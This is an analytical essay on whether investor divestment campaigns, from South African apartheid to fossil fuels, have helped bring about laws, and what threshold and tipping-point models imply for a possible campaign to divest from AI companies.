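Teoh, Welch and Wazzan studied 46 American companies with operations in South Africa, and American banks that lent there. They tested three kinds of news: pressure from legislators, pressure from shareholders, and companies' own decisions to leave. None had much discernible effect on the value of the companies or banks, or on South Africa's financial markets. The researchers thought American companies did too little business in South Africa for any of this to matter to their shareholders. They also found weak evidence that institutions bought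 more of a company's shares once it had left the country.

An event study measures only the effect of unexpected news. If investors had been expecting sanctions for months, prices would already have adjusted by the time Congress voted. According to Siming, in *Investor reactions to corporate decolonization*, some other studies of companies that left South Africa found that their shares beat the market, others found that they fell behind, and a few found no difference. The studies used different dates, companies and numbers of trading days.

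The small effect on share prices suggests one reason Congress was able to pass the Act, though it doesn't directly show whether divestment helped. If American companies earned very little in South Africa, sanctions cost their shareholders very little, and shareholders had little reason to oppose them. A cap on AI training runs would cost shareholders far more, so even if divestment made the difference in 1986, it might not be enough to get such a cap passed. A rule requiring developers to report accidents would be more like the South African sanctions, because it would cost shareholders less than a cap.

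Passing the law was also not the end of the matter, since Knight thought that the government may have enforced it poorly.

### Tobacco

The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio. Ansar and colleagues reasonably cite it as an early result of public awareness and stigma, but tobacco divestment began about a decade later, so it can't have contributed.

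Campaigners first pressed the American Medical Association to sell its tobacco shares. It refused, then sold $1.4 million worth after a public backlash. Harvard sold nearly $58 million worth in 1990, and its president cited the dangers of smoking and the marketing of cigarettes to teenagers. The large public pension funds waited until the mid-1990s, when federal regulators were already moving against the industry. In 1994 Mississippi sued tobacco companies to recover what it had spent treating smokers, and some 40 states eventually joined.

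Over three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 funds and organisations that might have divested from tobacco did so substantially, and they sold about $5 billion of shares. The big tobacco companies were worth $500 billion in 2013, and their value had been growing by nearly 15% a year since 1995. Yet tobacco is one of the most tightly regulated legal products in the world. This could mean that divestment doesn't have to be large to influence lawmakers, or that it was hardly necessary because the medical evidence and the states' lawsuits would have been enough.

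Meir Statman, who studies socially responsible investing, takes a view close to the more hopeful interpretation. In a passage that Ansar and colleagues quote, he argues that calls for divestment rallied tobacco's opponents to political action, which led to taxes and settlements worth many billions. On this account, it doesn't matter much whether a fund sells its shares, as long as the argument over selling brings together people who then lobby for a law.

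Researchers who studied the tobacco industry's internal documents found that Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, had tried to influence both the language of the divestment debate and the legal setting in which funds made their decisions. The company evidently thought divestment mattered, but it may have worried about its share price or reputation without expecting new laws.

Some of the tobacco legislation was also about divestment itself. Massachusetts passed a law that required its pension fund to sell all its tobacco shares and never buy more. A count of laws that followed the campaign could include this one, although it did not restrict cigarette sales.

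### Sudan

The order of events in the Sudan campaign fits the Oxford claim best. *A Divestment Campaign to Stop Genocide in Darfur* (Reeves, 2004) was promoting divestment by December 2004, while Sudan's government and allied militias were killing civilians in the Darfur region. By September 2006, a growing number of universities were ordering their endowments to divest, according to Institutional Investor's *Experts Question Impact of Sudanese Divestment Campaign* (2006). In March 2007 the Boston Foundation went further and shorted companies linked to the killing, meaning it borrowed their shares and sold them to profit if the price fell. President Bush signed the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act on 31 December 2007. By then or soon afterwards, investors had sold or frozen about $3.5 billion.

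The divestment campaign almost certainly influenced the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act. The Act allowed states and cities to divest from companies in certain Sudanese industries, such as oil, and protected fund managers who did so from some lawsuits. It also required companies seeking federal contracts to certify that they did no business in those industries in Sudan. So the campaign mostly won a law that made divestment easier. An equivalent law for AI would protect pension trustees who sold their Nvidia shares, but would not restrict what Nvidia and its customers do.

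The law also did little harm to American companies, because few of them had business in Sudan after the United States imposed broad sanctions in 1997. The campaign's main targets were Asian oil companies, which members of Congress had no reason to protect. Members have more reason to protect the American AI industry, which has offices, data centres and shareholders in many of their districts.

*When Does a Stock Boycott Work?* (Ding, 2020) examined institutional investors' trades in four of the targeted companies from 2001 to 2012. When the campaign was more intense, fewer institutions held the shares, and prices tended to be lower. Investors from countries with more sympathy for corporate social responsibility reacted more strongly. Annual reports suggested that the companies had also changed some of their policies and activities in Sudan.

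This is better evidence of a direct effect than there is for South Africa, but it covers only four companies. The campaign was probably most intense when the news from Darfur was worst, and bad news alone could have put investors off. An earlier paper on the same campaign, apparently a draft of this one, found that many institutions had not sold and that American investors as a group had increased their holdings. Sudan's oil kept flowing anyway, because the Asian companies stayed.

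### Fossil fuels

By about 2021, institutions managing $39.2 trillion had promised to divest from fossil fuels in some form, in the fastest-growing divestment campaign in history. That total exaggerates how much they sold, because it counts all the money they managed. Ansar and colleagues found that fossil fuel shares typically made up between 2% and 5% of a university's or public pension fund's money. Many pledges covered only coal. In the largest single sale that Carpendale mentions, Norway's national investment fund sold $9 billion of coal holdings, about 1% of what it owned.

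Researchers have found some effect on companies' ability to raise money. In one cross-country study that Carpendale describes, each 1% of a country's managed assets held by institutions that pledged to divest was associated with a 0.11% fall in new debt for its fossil fuel companies. At that rate, pledges from institutions holding a tenth of the assets would correspond to a fall of about 1.1%. Stricter climate policies might explain even this small difference, since countries where many funds divest are likely to have them, and they may lead banks to lend less to oil companies.

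Divestment announcements also move share prices briefly. One study of 24 announcements found that they affected the shares of 200 fossil fuel companies, but after ten days it could not separate the effect from that of other news. Research described by the Kellogg School of Management examined Ireland's decision to divest its national investment fund from fossil fuels. The fund sold few shares, but American companies lost significant value in the week when the news spread widely on Twitter. Cement makers and airlines also lost value, even though Ireland was not selling their shares. Companies with well-regarded plans to cut their emissions did not lose value.

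The researchers took this to mean that investors were reacting to the chance of tougher climate policy, and hardly at all to the sale itself. That would support the idea that divestment can make investors expect regulation, but Ireland's parliament had ordered this sale by law, so investors were learning what a legislature thought about oil. They would not have learned that from a church or university selling the same shares.

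No one has measured the campaign's effect on laws in a comparable way. The largest American climate law of the period, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, subsidised clean energy and put few limits on fossil fuels, and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025. Ansar and colleagues had expected the campaigners' demand for a ban on drilling to fail. They compared it to outlawing cigarettes, which governments had been unwilling to do even after almost everyone accepted that smoking kills. If the same holds for AI, divestment is more likely to help bring about taxes, reporting rules or safety tests than a ban on building superintelligence.

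### Laws that punish divestment

The fossil fuel campaign led fairly directly to one kind of law, but it was the opposite of what campaigners wanted. In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13 to discourage financial firms from abandoning oil and gas. The state had to keep a list of firms that refused, ended or penalised business with fossil fuel companies "without ordinary business purpose" (Runnels, *Texas Law Against Firms Boycotting Fossil Fuels Declared Unconstitutional*, 2026). Certain state funds then had to sell their investments in the listed firms, unless selling would probably lose them money or make their returns stray from a benchmark (Fenwick, *Strike Two for Texas*, 2026).

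Several large financial institutions were put on the list and could no longer compete for state contracts, according to Duckworth, Huber and Pierce in *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG ‘Boycott’ Law*. A public stand against oil had therefore become expensive for a bank with a lot of business in Texas. Other Republican states passed similar laws.

On 4 February 2026, federal judge Alan Albright struck down the Texas law. He found it too vague and said it violated the First Amendment by penalising "companies for all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels", as Bloomberg Law's *Texas' Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge* (2026) reported. The ruling should help private firms that want to avoid an industry on moral grounds and say so. It probably helps state pension fund trustees less, because a state can generally tell its own funds how to invest.

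AI companies could get the same protection. Texas had reason to defend oil and gas, since the state produces nearly a quarter of US energy, according to ESG Today's *Texas Judge Strikes Down Law Blacklisting Investment Firms*. It also has some of the country's biggest data-centre projects. If banks began refusing loans to data centres for moral reasons, Texas legislators would already know how to write a law against it, and would presumably write it more carefully after Albright's ruling.

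### Why the order of events proves little

The Oxford researchers included every campaign they knew of, but people are more likely to remember campaigns that had some effect. Nobody knows how many others failed. Suppose activists had started 30 divestment campaigns, and 21 of them had faded after a few student meetings and were never written about. If four of the other nine were followed by laws, the success rate would be 13% across all 30 campaigns, instead of the 44% calculated from the nine that are remembered.

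The nine omit at least one large campaign, the one for boycott, divestment and sanctions against Israel. Palestinian groups launched it in 2005, eight years before the Oxford study. Animal Charity Evaluators notes that Israel's cost of capital fell while the campaign continued. The campaign's clearest legislative result in the United States has been laws against boycotting Israel, passed by more than 30 states. Including this campaign would have made "almost every" even harder to defend.

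Public anger can also produce both divestment and a law, without either causing the other. Carpendale points out that institutions tend to divest in large numbers only when much of the public already agrees with the cause, and by then legislators may be ready to act anyway. Campaigners may choose industries already in trouble, so the industry's later decline looks like the campaign's achievement.

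The effect of a divestment campaign would be especially hard to isolate for AI, because most Americans already wanted AI safety rules in 2025, when there was no significant campaign. If a campaign took off in 2027 and Congress passed a law in 2028, supporters would probably credit the campaign, although the law might have passed without it.

Laws and the expectation of laws can also cause divestment. Some pension funds sold their tobacco holdings because they feared regulation, and funds that expect a law may sell well before it passes. So when divestment comes before a law, it doesn't necessarily help cause it.

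Finally, campaigners rarely use divestment alone. Opponents of apartheid also organised boycotts of South African sport and culture, and consumer groups threatened companies directly. The cosmetics maker Revlon gave up its South African business because customers threatened not to buy its products. A member of Congress who voted for sanctions in 1986 had probably heard from several of these groups and may not have known which had been persuasive.

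The two reviews for the animal movement reached cautious conclusions for these reasons. Animal Charity Evaluators repeats the Oxford claim about legislation and thinks divestment's indirect effects have probably been positive. But it calls the evidence "not particularly robust", because there have been so few campaigns and divestment was usually only part of a larger effort. It suggests that animal groups would do better with undercover investigations of farms. Carpendale is more sceptical and concludes that the evidence is too weak to justify spending much on such campaigns. The investors, activists and researchers whom Animal Ask interviewed agreed that it was hard or impossible to separate the effect of stigma from that of activists' other work. Those with media experience did see one advantage, that the financial press is more likely to report a divestment announcement than other kinds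 of protest.

Both reviews compared divestment with methods that animal groups had already tested. People who want AI regulation have fewer such methods, so a weak case for divestment might matter more to them. They would still have to compare it with lobbying legislators, which is a more direct way to change the law.

### What good evidence would look like

Chance can decide whether a proposal becomes law, as a tied vote in Sweden's parliament shows. The 1973 election had given the left and the right 175 seats each, and parliament settled tied votes by drawing lots. On 30 May 1974, members voted 154 to 154 on a proposal to ban Swedish companies from operating in South Africa, Namibia and Portugal's African colonies. A member of parliament drew one of two ballots from a box, and the ban failed.

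Siming used this draw to estimate how the ban would have affected shareholders. Eleven listed companies, including Electrolux and the bearing maker SKF, had business in the places the ban covered. Over the next two trading days, their shares rose by about 1.2% more than would be expected from the market's movement. Investors should have given the ban a 50% chance before the draw, so share prices would have been halfway between their values with and without it. The ban would therefore have reduced these companies' value by roughly 2.4%.

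Public opinion in Sweden was the same just before and just after the draw, so it can't explain the rise. However, Siming's study is about the effect of a law on share prices. For AI, we need to know the effect of divestment on laws, and no one has found a lottery that decided which institutions would divest.

Close votes on divestment could serve almost as well. Suppose many pension boards and city councils vote on whether to sell AI shares, and some of the motions pass or fail by a single vote. Places where the motion barely passed should be much like places where it barely failed in wealth, politics and attitudes to AI. Researchers could follow the state legislators and members of Congress who represent both groups. If legislators from the places that divested later became more likely than the others to vote for AI regulation, divestment would be the best explanation. The South African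 campaign, in which 90 cities and 26 states took some kind of action, might have produced enough close votes for a rough test.

Such a study would measure local pressure well, but it could miss the influence of national publicity, an important part of the effect. If one famous university sells its shares and the news changes minds across the country, that will influence legislators in both groups of places, and the comparison will show no difference between them.

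AI campaigners are well placed to collect this evidence because they have hardly started. They could publish a list of every board they plan to approach and note how the local legislators have voted on AI so far. They would have to keep boards on the list even if they refuse to divest.

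## Why might the effect come suddenly?

A divestment campaign could gain members for years without visibly changing share prices or laws, and then change both within a few months. This could happen if each sale makes the next one easier but most investors wait until enough others have sold. Studies of this kind of waiting, using models and online games, show that sudden change is possible. One of the models deals with divestment from fossil fuels. There is much less evidence on how often sudden change happens outside a model, or on how many investors it would take.

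### A crowd of 100 people

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, and a person's threshold is the point at which joining seems worth the risk. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person may wait until 80 others are rioting.

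Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else in the square will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds differ only in one slightly more cautious member. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would report the first as a crowd of radicals, and the second as "a demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens.

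A short formula describes how the riot grows:

p(next) = F(p(now))

Here p is the fraction of the crowd that is rioting, and F(p) is the fraction whose threshold is p or lower. If 60% are rioting now, the rioters in the next round will be everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The riot stops growing when F(p) equals p.

Large jumps can also happen when thresholds don't form such a neat sequence. Granovetter modeled a crowd whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, hardly anyone rioted. As he spread them out, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At that point, just enough people had low thresholds to set off the large group in the middle. The average threshold was 25 throughout, so a survey of average willingness would not have shown the change.

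Chance also affects how many people riot. If 100 people gather at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. There is a 14% chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so only one person riots. About half of these crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, while the rest can produce many more, even though they all come from the same city.

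### Endowments that wait for their peers

University endowments have good reasons to behave like this crowd. Trustees who sell AI shares before anyone else have to defend an unusual decision to donors, and perhaps to a court. If 30 similar universities have already sold, they can say they are following normal practice. Selling may also become cheaper, because outside fund managers might exclude a whole sector for 30 clients, though Cambridge found that they won't do it for one.

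Earlier campaigns spread from churches to universities and then to the wider market, as one would expect if institutions were waiting for each other. But the larger institutions may simply have taken longer to decide.

Suppose there are 100 endowments, and ten will sell their AI shares whatever the others do. Each of the other 90 has a threshold, which is the number of endowments that must sell before it will sell without being persuaded. The lowest threshold is 15, and the rest are close together above it. Campaigners easily get the first ten to sell, then spend several years persuading four more. With 14 sellers, they still see no sign that anyone is following. If they persuade one more, most of the others sell too. The fifteenth endowment would probably get the credit, although the campaign needed the previous 14 just as much.

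When 14 of 100 university boards have sold, outsiders can't tell how close the campaign is to setting off many more sales. The other 86 may be waiting for one more sale, or they may have decided never to sell. Asking them would help only a little, because a trustee who wants to turn student campaigners away politely has good reason to say that the university is watching what its peers do.

Some peers matter more than others. Granovetter gives the example of a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting. If they weighed everyone equally, they would stay out. But if they know 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and give friends twice the weight of strangers, it looks to them as if 63 out of 120 are rioting. That is 52.5%, so they join. Harvard's trustees probably pay more attention to Yale than to a small college in another state. Campaigners might therefore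 do better with five divestments in one close group of universities than with five scattered across the country.

However, friendships probably won't be enough to get a badly stalled campaign moving. When Granovetter's team added friendships to simulations of the crowd that stops at one rioter, the number of rioters rarely rose above five to ten. In the crowd where everybody had rioted, adding friendships usually kept the riot from spreading to everyone, and the most common result became a single rioter.

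One person probably matters less in a real crowd than in these examples, where everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so more predictable. If someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after seeing only one rioter, the riot can spread even when nobody has a threshold of 1. An endowment might likewise sell before its threshold is reached because it has a new chair or a determined donor.

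Endowments can also reverse a decision to divest, whereas nobody who joins the riot in Granovetter's basic model leaves it. A board that sold its AI shares in 2027 and then saw their price double could buy them back in 2029, and other boards might follow.

Even if selling grew smoothly, its effect on the law could be sudden, because legislatures have thresholds too. When all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote, a bill needs 218 votes to pass. A campaign that raised support for an AI bill from 150 members to 210 would have achieved a great deal, but the bill would still fail.

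### How far one sale can spread

A simpler calculation leaves out thresholds. Suppose each institution that divests prompts r others, on average, to sell when they otherwise wouldn't have. One sale leads to r more, those lead to r × r more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| Further sales prompted by each sale (r) | Total sales, including the original one |
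|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

A campaign that steadily became more persuasive would gain little from this for a long time. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 adds one sale to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit, and selling continues until no institutions that might sell are left.

The formula also shows why the total is hard to forecast. Even if a researcher measured r remarkably well and narrowed it to between 0.85 and 0.95, the total could still be anywhere from about 7 to 20.

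These totals are averages, and individual chains of sales vary a lot. If the number of imitators per sale follows a Poisson distribution, the simplest model of chance variation, then even at r = 0.9 about 41% of sales have no imitators, while a few start very long chains. Campaigners therefore learn little about r from seeing that nobody imitated one university's sale.

A bigger problem is that r probably changes as a campaign grows. In the example of the 100 endowments, the sales between the tenth and the fourteenth prompt no others, but the fifteenth sets off a long chain of sales. Someone who measured r during the slow years would conclude that divestment doesn't spread.

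An estimate of r will also be too high if it counts every institution that sells later as an imitator. Some of the universities that divested from fossil fuels after 2012 would have done so anyway, because their students demanded it or coal had become a poor investment. A sale can also discourage others from selling. After Texas began to blacklist financial firms for avoiding oil and gas, a bank with business there had a strong reason not to follow its peers.

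r counts only sellers. Each sale has a buyer, so even ten sales instead of one may barely change the price. To estimate how a cascade affects a company or a law, one also has to model the buyers.

### A model of investors, prices and a climate law

Ewers, Donges and colleagues simulated fossil fuel divestment in *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble if investors' beliefs tip* (2019). Their model has 400 investors who trade shares, influence each other's beliefs and affect the chance of a strict climate law.

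The model has one fossil fuel company, which extracts fuel at a constant rate and finds new reserves just as fast. The carbon budget is the amount the company could still extract if the law came into force. With the standard settings, the company uses up this budget in 100 months. If the law is in force by then, the company goes bankrupt.

Each investor puts all their money either into the company or into an alternative asset that pays a fairly steady dividend. How much they think the company's shares are worth depends on whether they expect the law:

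value = D × (1 − e^(−iT))/i

D is the monthly dividend per share, i is the discount rate of 0.5% a month, and T is the number of months the investor expects the company to keep extracting. Sceptics, who don't expect the law, count the whole 200-month reserve, so they value a share at about 126 months of dividends. Believers count only the 100 months until the budget runs out, so they value it at about 79. After 50 months the believers' figure has fallen to about 44, while the sceptics' figure hasn't changed because the company keeps replacing its reserves.

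Investors buy the shares when the price is below what they think the shares are worth, and otherwise they sell. Socially responsible investors do the same until they expect the law to pass, and then they refuse to own the shares at any price.

Ewers and colleagues assumed that beliefs spread through personal contact. Every month, some investors each pick an acquaintance at random. If the two disagree about the law, the investor has a one in ten chance of dropping the acquaintance and finding one who shares their view. Otherwise the investor may adopt the acquaintance's belief, and is more likely to if the acquaintance has been making more money. Socially responsible investors who have divested are assumed to be especially persuasive.

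Under these rules, early selling hardly affects the price. When believers sell, the price dips below what sceptics think the shares are worth, so sceptics with money in the other asset buy. The price can stay close to the sceptics' valuation as long as enough of them still have money to move into the shares.

Eventually, too few sceptics may be left to buy the shares. The next buyers are believers who aren't socially responsible, and they will pay at most 62% of what the sceptics would, or less if the company has already used up part of the budget, so the price could fall a long way. When it does, investors who still hold the shares lose money and those who sold seem to have judged well. More people then adopt the sellers' belief in the law and sell too, which lowers the price further.

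Runs of the simulation can end in quite different ways, partly by chance:

- Belief in the law dies out. The share price stays high and the company extracts more than the carbon budget allows.
- Belief spreads, the price collapses, and the law arrives while part of the budget is left. The company goes bankrupt once it has used up the rest.
- The law arrives after the company has already used up the budget, and the company goes bankrupt immediately.
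- The price falls, but investors stop expecting the law before it comes. They buy the shares back and the company carries on.

Ewers and colleagues found that it was enough to start the collapse if 10% to 20% of investors were socially responsible, meaning they would be willing to sell on moral grounds once they expected a law. This is not the proportion who must sell, since many investors who care only about money are also selling by the time the price collapses.

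### How the model turns belief into law

In the model, the chance that the law comes into force in a given month depends only on u, the fraction of investors who don't expect it:

monthly chance = e^(−20u)

Each time u falls by ten percentage points, the chance becomes about 7.4 times as large. When nearly everyone is unconvinced, the chance is so small that this increase makes no practical difference.

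| Investors who don't expect the law (u) | Monthly chance by the formula | Monthly chance if the limit is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 4.9 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 55 | 1 in 550 |
| 10% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 74 |
| 0% | Certain | 1 in 10 |

The last column is there because the paper's formula doesn't match its description. Ewers and colleagues write that the monthly chance approaches 0.1 as all investors become convinced, but their formula gives 1 when u is zero. The simplest correction is to multiply it by 0.1. Each ten-point fall in u would still multiply the chance by 7.4, but the average wait for the law would be ten times as long. With 10% of investors unconvinced, it would be about six years instead of seven months. No corrected version seems to have appeared, and the Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, still lists the study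 as a working paper.

The error may not matter much for the price collapse, because investors in the model copy each other and never calculate the chance of a law. It matters more for estimating how soon regulation would follow.

Even the corrected formula is an assumption about politics. Suppose campaigners convince 40 of the 400 investors that the law will pass. If no investor expected it beforehand, the monthly chance of it passing rises from 1 in 485 million to 1 in 66 million. If all but 80 already expected it, the chance rises from 1 in 55 to 1 in 7. The effect is this sudden because the researchers chose the number 20 in the formula. If they had chosen 5, each ten-point fall in the percentage of investors who doubt the law would multiply the chance by only 1.6, and the law would be fairly likely to pass within a year when half the investors still doubted it.

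### Would AI investors behave like this?

The link from investors' beliefs to the law is the weakest part of the model when applied to AI. Members of Congress can see what their voters, donors and party leaders want, but they have little reason to pass a law because fund managers expect one. Investors who expect a cap on training runs might pay for more lobbying against it. Their expectations could also help by discouraging the construction of data centres that a cap would make useless. But nobody has measured this effect, and there is no reason to think it would be as steep as the one in the formula.

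In the model, selling shares affects the law only if it lowers the share price, which makes the believers look successful and spreads their belief. The company extracts the same amount of fuel each month whatever its shares are worth, so a lower price does not slow it down. The model is therefore no evidence that divestment can leave AI companies short of money, and people who cite it should argue for the political route.

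A collapse is also easier to produce when there is only one listed company. AI has dozens of important companies, some of them private and some in China. If the shares of one American developer collapsed, a competitor could hire its researchers and take over its computing contracts. A law would have to cover all of these companies, so investors who expected regulation in one country might move their money to another.

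AI has no real counterpart to the carbon budget. Once the law is in force, the fossil fuel company has to close when it uses up its budget. Believers therefore expect its shares to become worthless on a particular date, and they will pay less as that date approaches. A cap on the size of training runs would still let AI developers sell their existing models for as long as customers wanted them. Believers might value an AI company at 60% of its current price, but that figure wouldn't shrink month by month. A rule that required safety tests would affect the price even less. So a change in beliefs about AI law would probably cause a smaller fall in share prices than in the model, unless investors expected something close to a ban.

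The most realistic assumption may be that investors copy other investors who have been successful, and recently this would have worked against campaigners. AI-related shares have done so much better than the wider market that, in the model, investors who ignored the risk of regulation would have looked successful and their view would have spread. A crash would have the opposite effect, even if it had nothing to do with AI safety. Campaigners might then gain many supporters in a few months without changing their arguments.

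Willing investors are also far short of 10% to 20%. Those who refuse AI shares because they fear advanced AI probably own far less than 2% of the market. They may also differ from the model's socially responsible investors, who keep their shares until they expect a law. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may well want to sell because they think Congress will do nothing.

Fossil fuels provide a rough check on the model. Oil company shares did not collapse even after institutions managing trillions of dollars promised to divest, and they rose strongly in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. This shows that a very large number of pledges can accumulate without setting off the collapse. It doesn't refute Ewers and colleagues, because many of the pledges covered only coal and few investors expected a strict worldwide climate law.

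### An experiment with committed minorities

Campaigners sometimes say that a committed minority of 25% can change a whole society. The figure comes from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants could see only their own and their partner's choices. Every group quickly settled on one name.

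The researchers then added people who worked for them and always used a different name. They ran five pairs of groups, with this minority below 25% in one group and at 25% or slightly more in the other. In the groups with the smaller minority, only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name by the final round. Most of the ordinary members adopted it in all five groups with the larger minority. Where the minority made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% did. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

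This is good evidence that a minority can have almost no effect at one size and take over at a slightly larger one. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. Anyone counting its converts would have thought it was making no progress.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In the model they used to predict the results, the threshold is lower when people remember fewer past rounds. Earlier studies had suggested thresholds from 10% to 40%. The experiment doesn't support the low end of that range, so it isn't evidence that 10% of investors would be enough.

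Selling shares also differs from naming a face in ways that make it harder to spread. The players had no reason to prefer one name to the other, and they earned money by matching their partners. Pension fund trustees may want to match their peers for the sake of their reputation, but their fund may lose money by divesting even if every other fund does the same. Widespread selling also makes the shares cheaper, which gives neutral investors a reason to buy them.

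The experiment fits the AI industry's reputation better than its share price. People decide partly by convention whether it is acceptable for a university to own AI shares or for a politician to take AI money, and they look to each other for the answer. But many people have jobs or savings that depend on AI, and they would be slower to switch than players in a naming game. Centola and colleagues expected, based on their model, that a bias towards the established name would raise the threshold only slightly, but their experiment didn't test this.

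### Are tipping points claimed too freely?

Under a widely used definition, a social tipping point is one where a small change inevitably triggers a much larger and often irreversible one through self-reinforcing feedback. Many climate researchers have looked for such points, hoping to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth’s climate by 2050* (Otto, Donges and colleagues, 2020) lists divestment as one of six interventions that might trigger one. The study relied partly on a survey of experts. Those who named financial markets rated their confidence that this tipping point would occur and greatly help decarbonisation at an average of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 6, between "rather uncertain" and "rather confident".

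Otto and colleagues also write that simulations show "just 9% of investors could tip the system". They cite the model by Ewers and colleagues, whose own summary gives 10% to 20%. The 9% may come from one particular set of simulations. Either way, within a year a result from a simulation of 400 investors and one company had become a claim about investors in general, without its most important assumptions. Using it to argue for AI divestment would take it even further from what was modelled.

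Some models can't be used to estimate how likely tipping is, because their builders chose settings that would produce it. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) describes a simulation in which a committed minority changes public opinion on climate policy. Unless otherwise stated, its settings are chosen so that opinion tips in about half of the runs. The paper states this openly and presents its results as qualitative. This is a reasonable way to study what happens after opinion tips, but the one-in-two chance isn't an estimate for the real world.

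Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that researchers now use "tipping point" for so many things, from melting ice sheets to food waste, that the term explains little, and that it suggests a precise threshold even where none may exist. The idea began with research on American neighbourhoods, which supposedly changed from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white population passed a certain level. Later evidence has cast doubt even on that case.

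Kopp and colleagues also point out that social changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades. If a famous university sold its shares in AI companies just before Congress passed an AI law, the sale would look like the tipping point, even if the law resulted mostly from years of research, accidents, lobbying and local protests.

They recommend asking separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it reinforces itself and whether it is irreversible. For AI divestment, the three answers could easily differ. Institutions might start selling abruptly after a serious accident. Their sales might encourage others to sell, though investors looking for bargains would offset some of the effect on prices. It is hard to see why any of this would be irreversible, since funds can buy shares back and a later Congress can repeal a law. Otto and colleagues note that stock markets can change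 within hours, but that such shifts rarely change society much unless institutions change too. When critics argued that their study needed a deeper analysis of social movements, Otto, Donges and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Smith et al* (2020) and hoped that other researchers would examine each proposed intervention critically.

*Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) reports that most research on social tipping remains theoretical because measuring it is expensive. Whether a researcher sees a tipping point can also depend on the period studied. Ten years of steady growth in divestment might look like a sudden jump on a chart that covers a century. The review also cites a rule that case studies must include evidence of the feedback that drove a change, because fast change alone is not enough to show a tipping point.

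To tell whether sales of AI shares had prompted further sales, researchers would need to find out why each institution sold. If 50 endowments dropped their AI shares in the six months after an AI system caused a disaster, they might all have been reacting to the disaster rather than to each other. Minutes of board meetings would be better evidence than the number of sales. If the minutes showed that trustees had rejected divestment twice, then approved it after three similar universities sold, citing those sales, the campaign had probably reached the trustees' threshold for selling.

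## How can the effect of one investor's divestment be estimated?

Nobody can reliably estimate the effect of one investor's divestment from AI, because nobody knows how much divestment it would take to change the law. The calculation is fairly simple, though, and doing it shows which missing facts matter most. A $1 billion sale might raise the chance of regulation by less than one in a million or by a few tenths of a percentage point, depending on how many others sell and how uncertain we are about the amount needed.

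### The proportional shortcut

Some people who fear AI use a shortcut, which is to assign each investor a share of the expected harm equal to their share of the total investment. Suppose advanced AI has a one in eight chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is an expected loss of a billion lives. If the world invests $2 trillion in AI, each $2,000 accounts for one expected death. By this reasoning, withholding $2,000 does as much good as saving a stranger's life.

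The argument is that if AI development as a whole does more harm than good, so does the average contribution to it. Someone who knows nothing else about a particular contribution should therefore presume that it is harmful, and the more dangerous they think AI is, the stronger that presumption should be. People who make this argument apply it to money that reaches developers, such as subscriptions and purchases of new shares, rather than to trades in existing shares.

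The presumption depends on which contributions people group together. If everyone stopped emitting carbon tomorrow, there would soon be famine, so emissions as a whole still do more good than harm, even though an extra flight makes global warming worse. Defenders can answer that less is better within the range of emissions the world is likely to produce. The presumption then still holds, but it is weak, because investors usually know more about a decision than which group it belongs to. They know, for instance, that somebody else will buy their shares.

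The same shortcut appears in climate ethics. It divides one person's emissions by all the emissions responsible for climate change and multiplies the result by the total harm. Gesang points out in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* that this is not an expected-utility analysis, which would weigh each possible effect by its probability.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, altogether rejects judging a person's effect by their share of what a group achieves. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives. If one of them had instead saved a single person elsewhere, 26 people would have lived, so comparing shares leads to the wrong choice.

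Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, discuss a similar case from the philosopher Julia Nefsky. Two starving hikers can get food only from a machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which together buy three bars. A third adds a quarter. By the proportional shortcut, the quarter paid for about 1.6% of the food, but the hikers would have had three bars without it.

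AI funding and AI law also don't change in proportion to how much one investor divests, because other investors replace most of the lost money and a bill either passes or fails.

### Marginal and average effect

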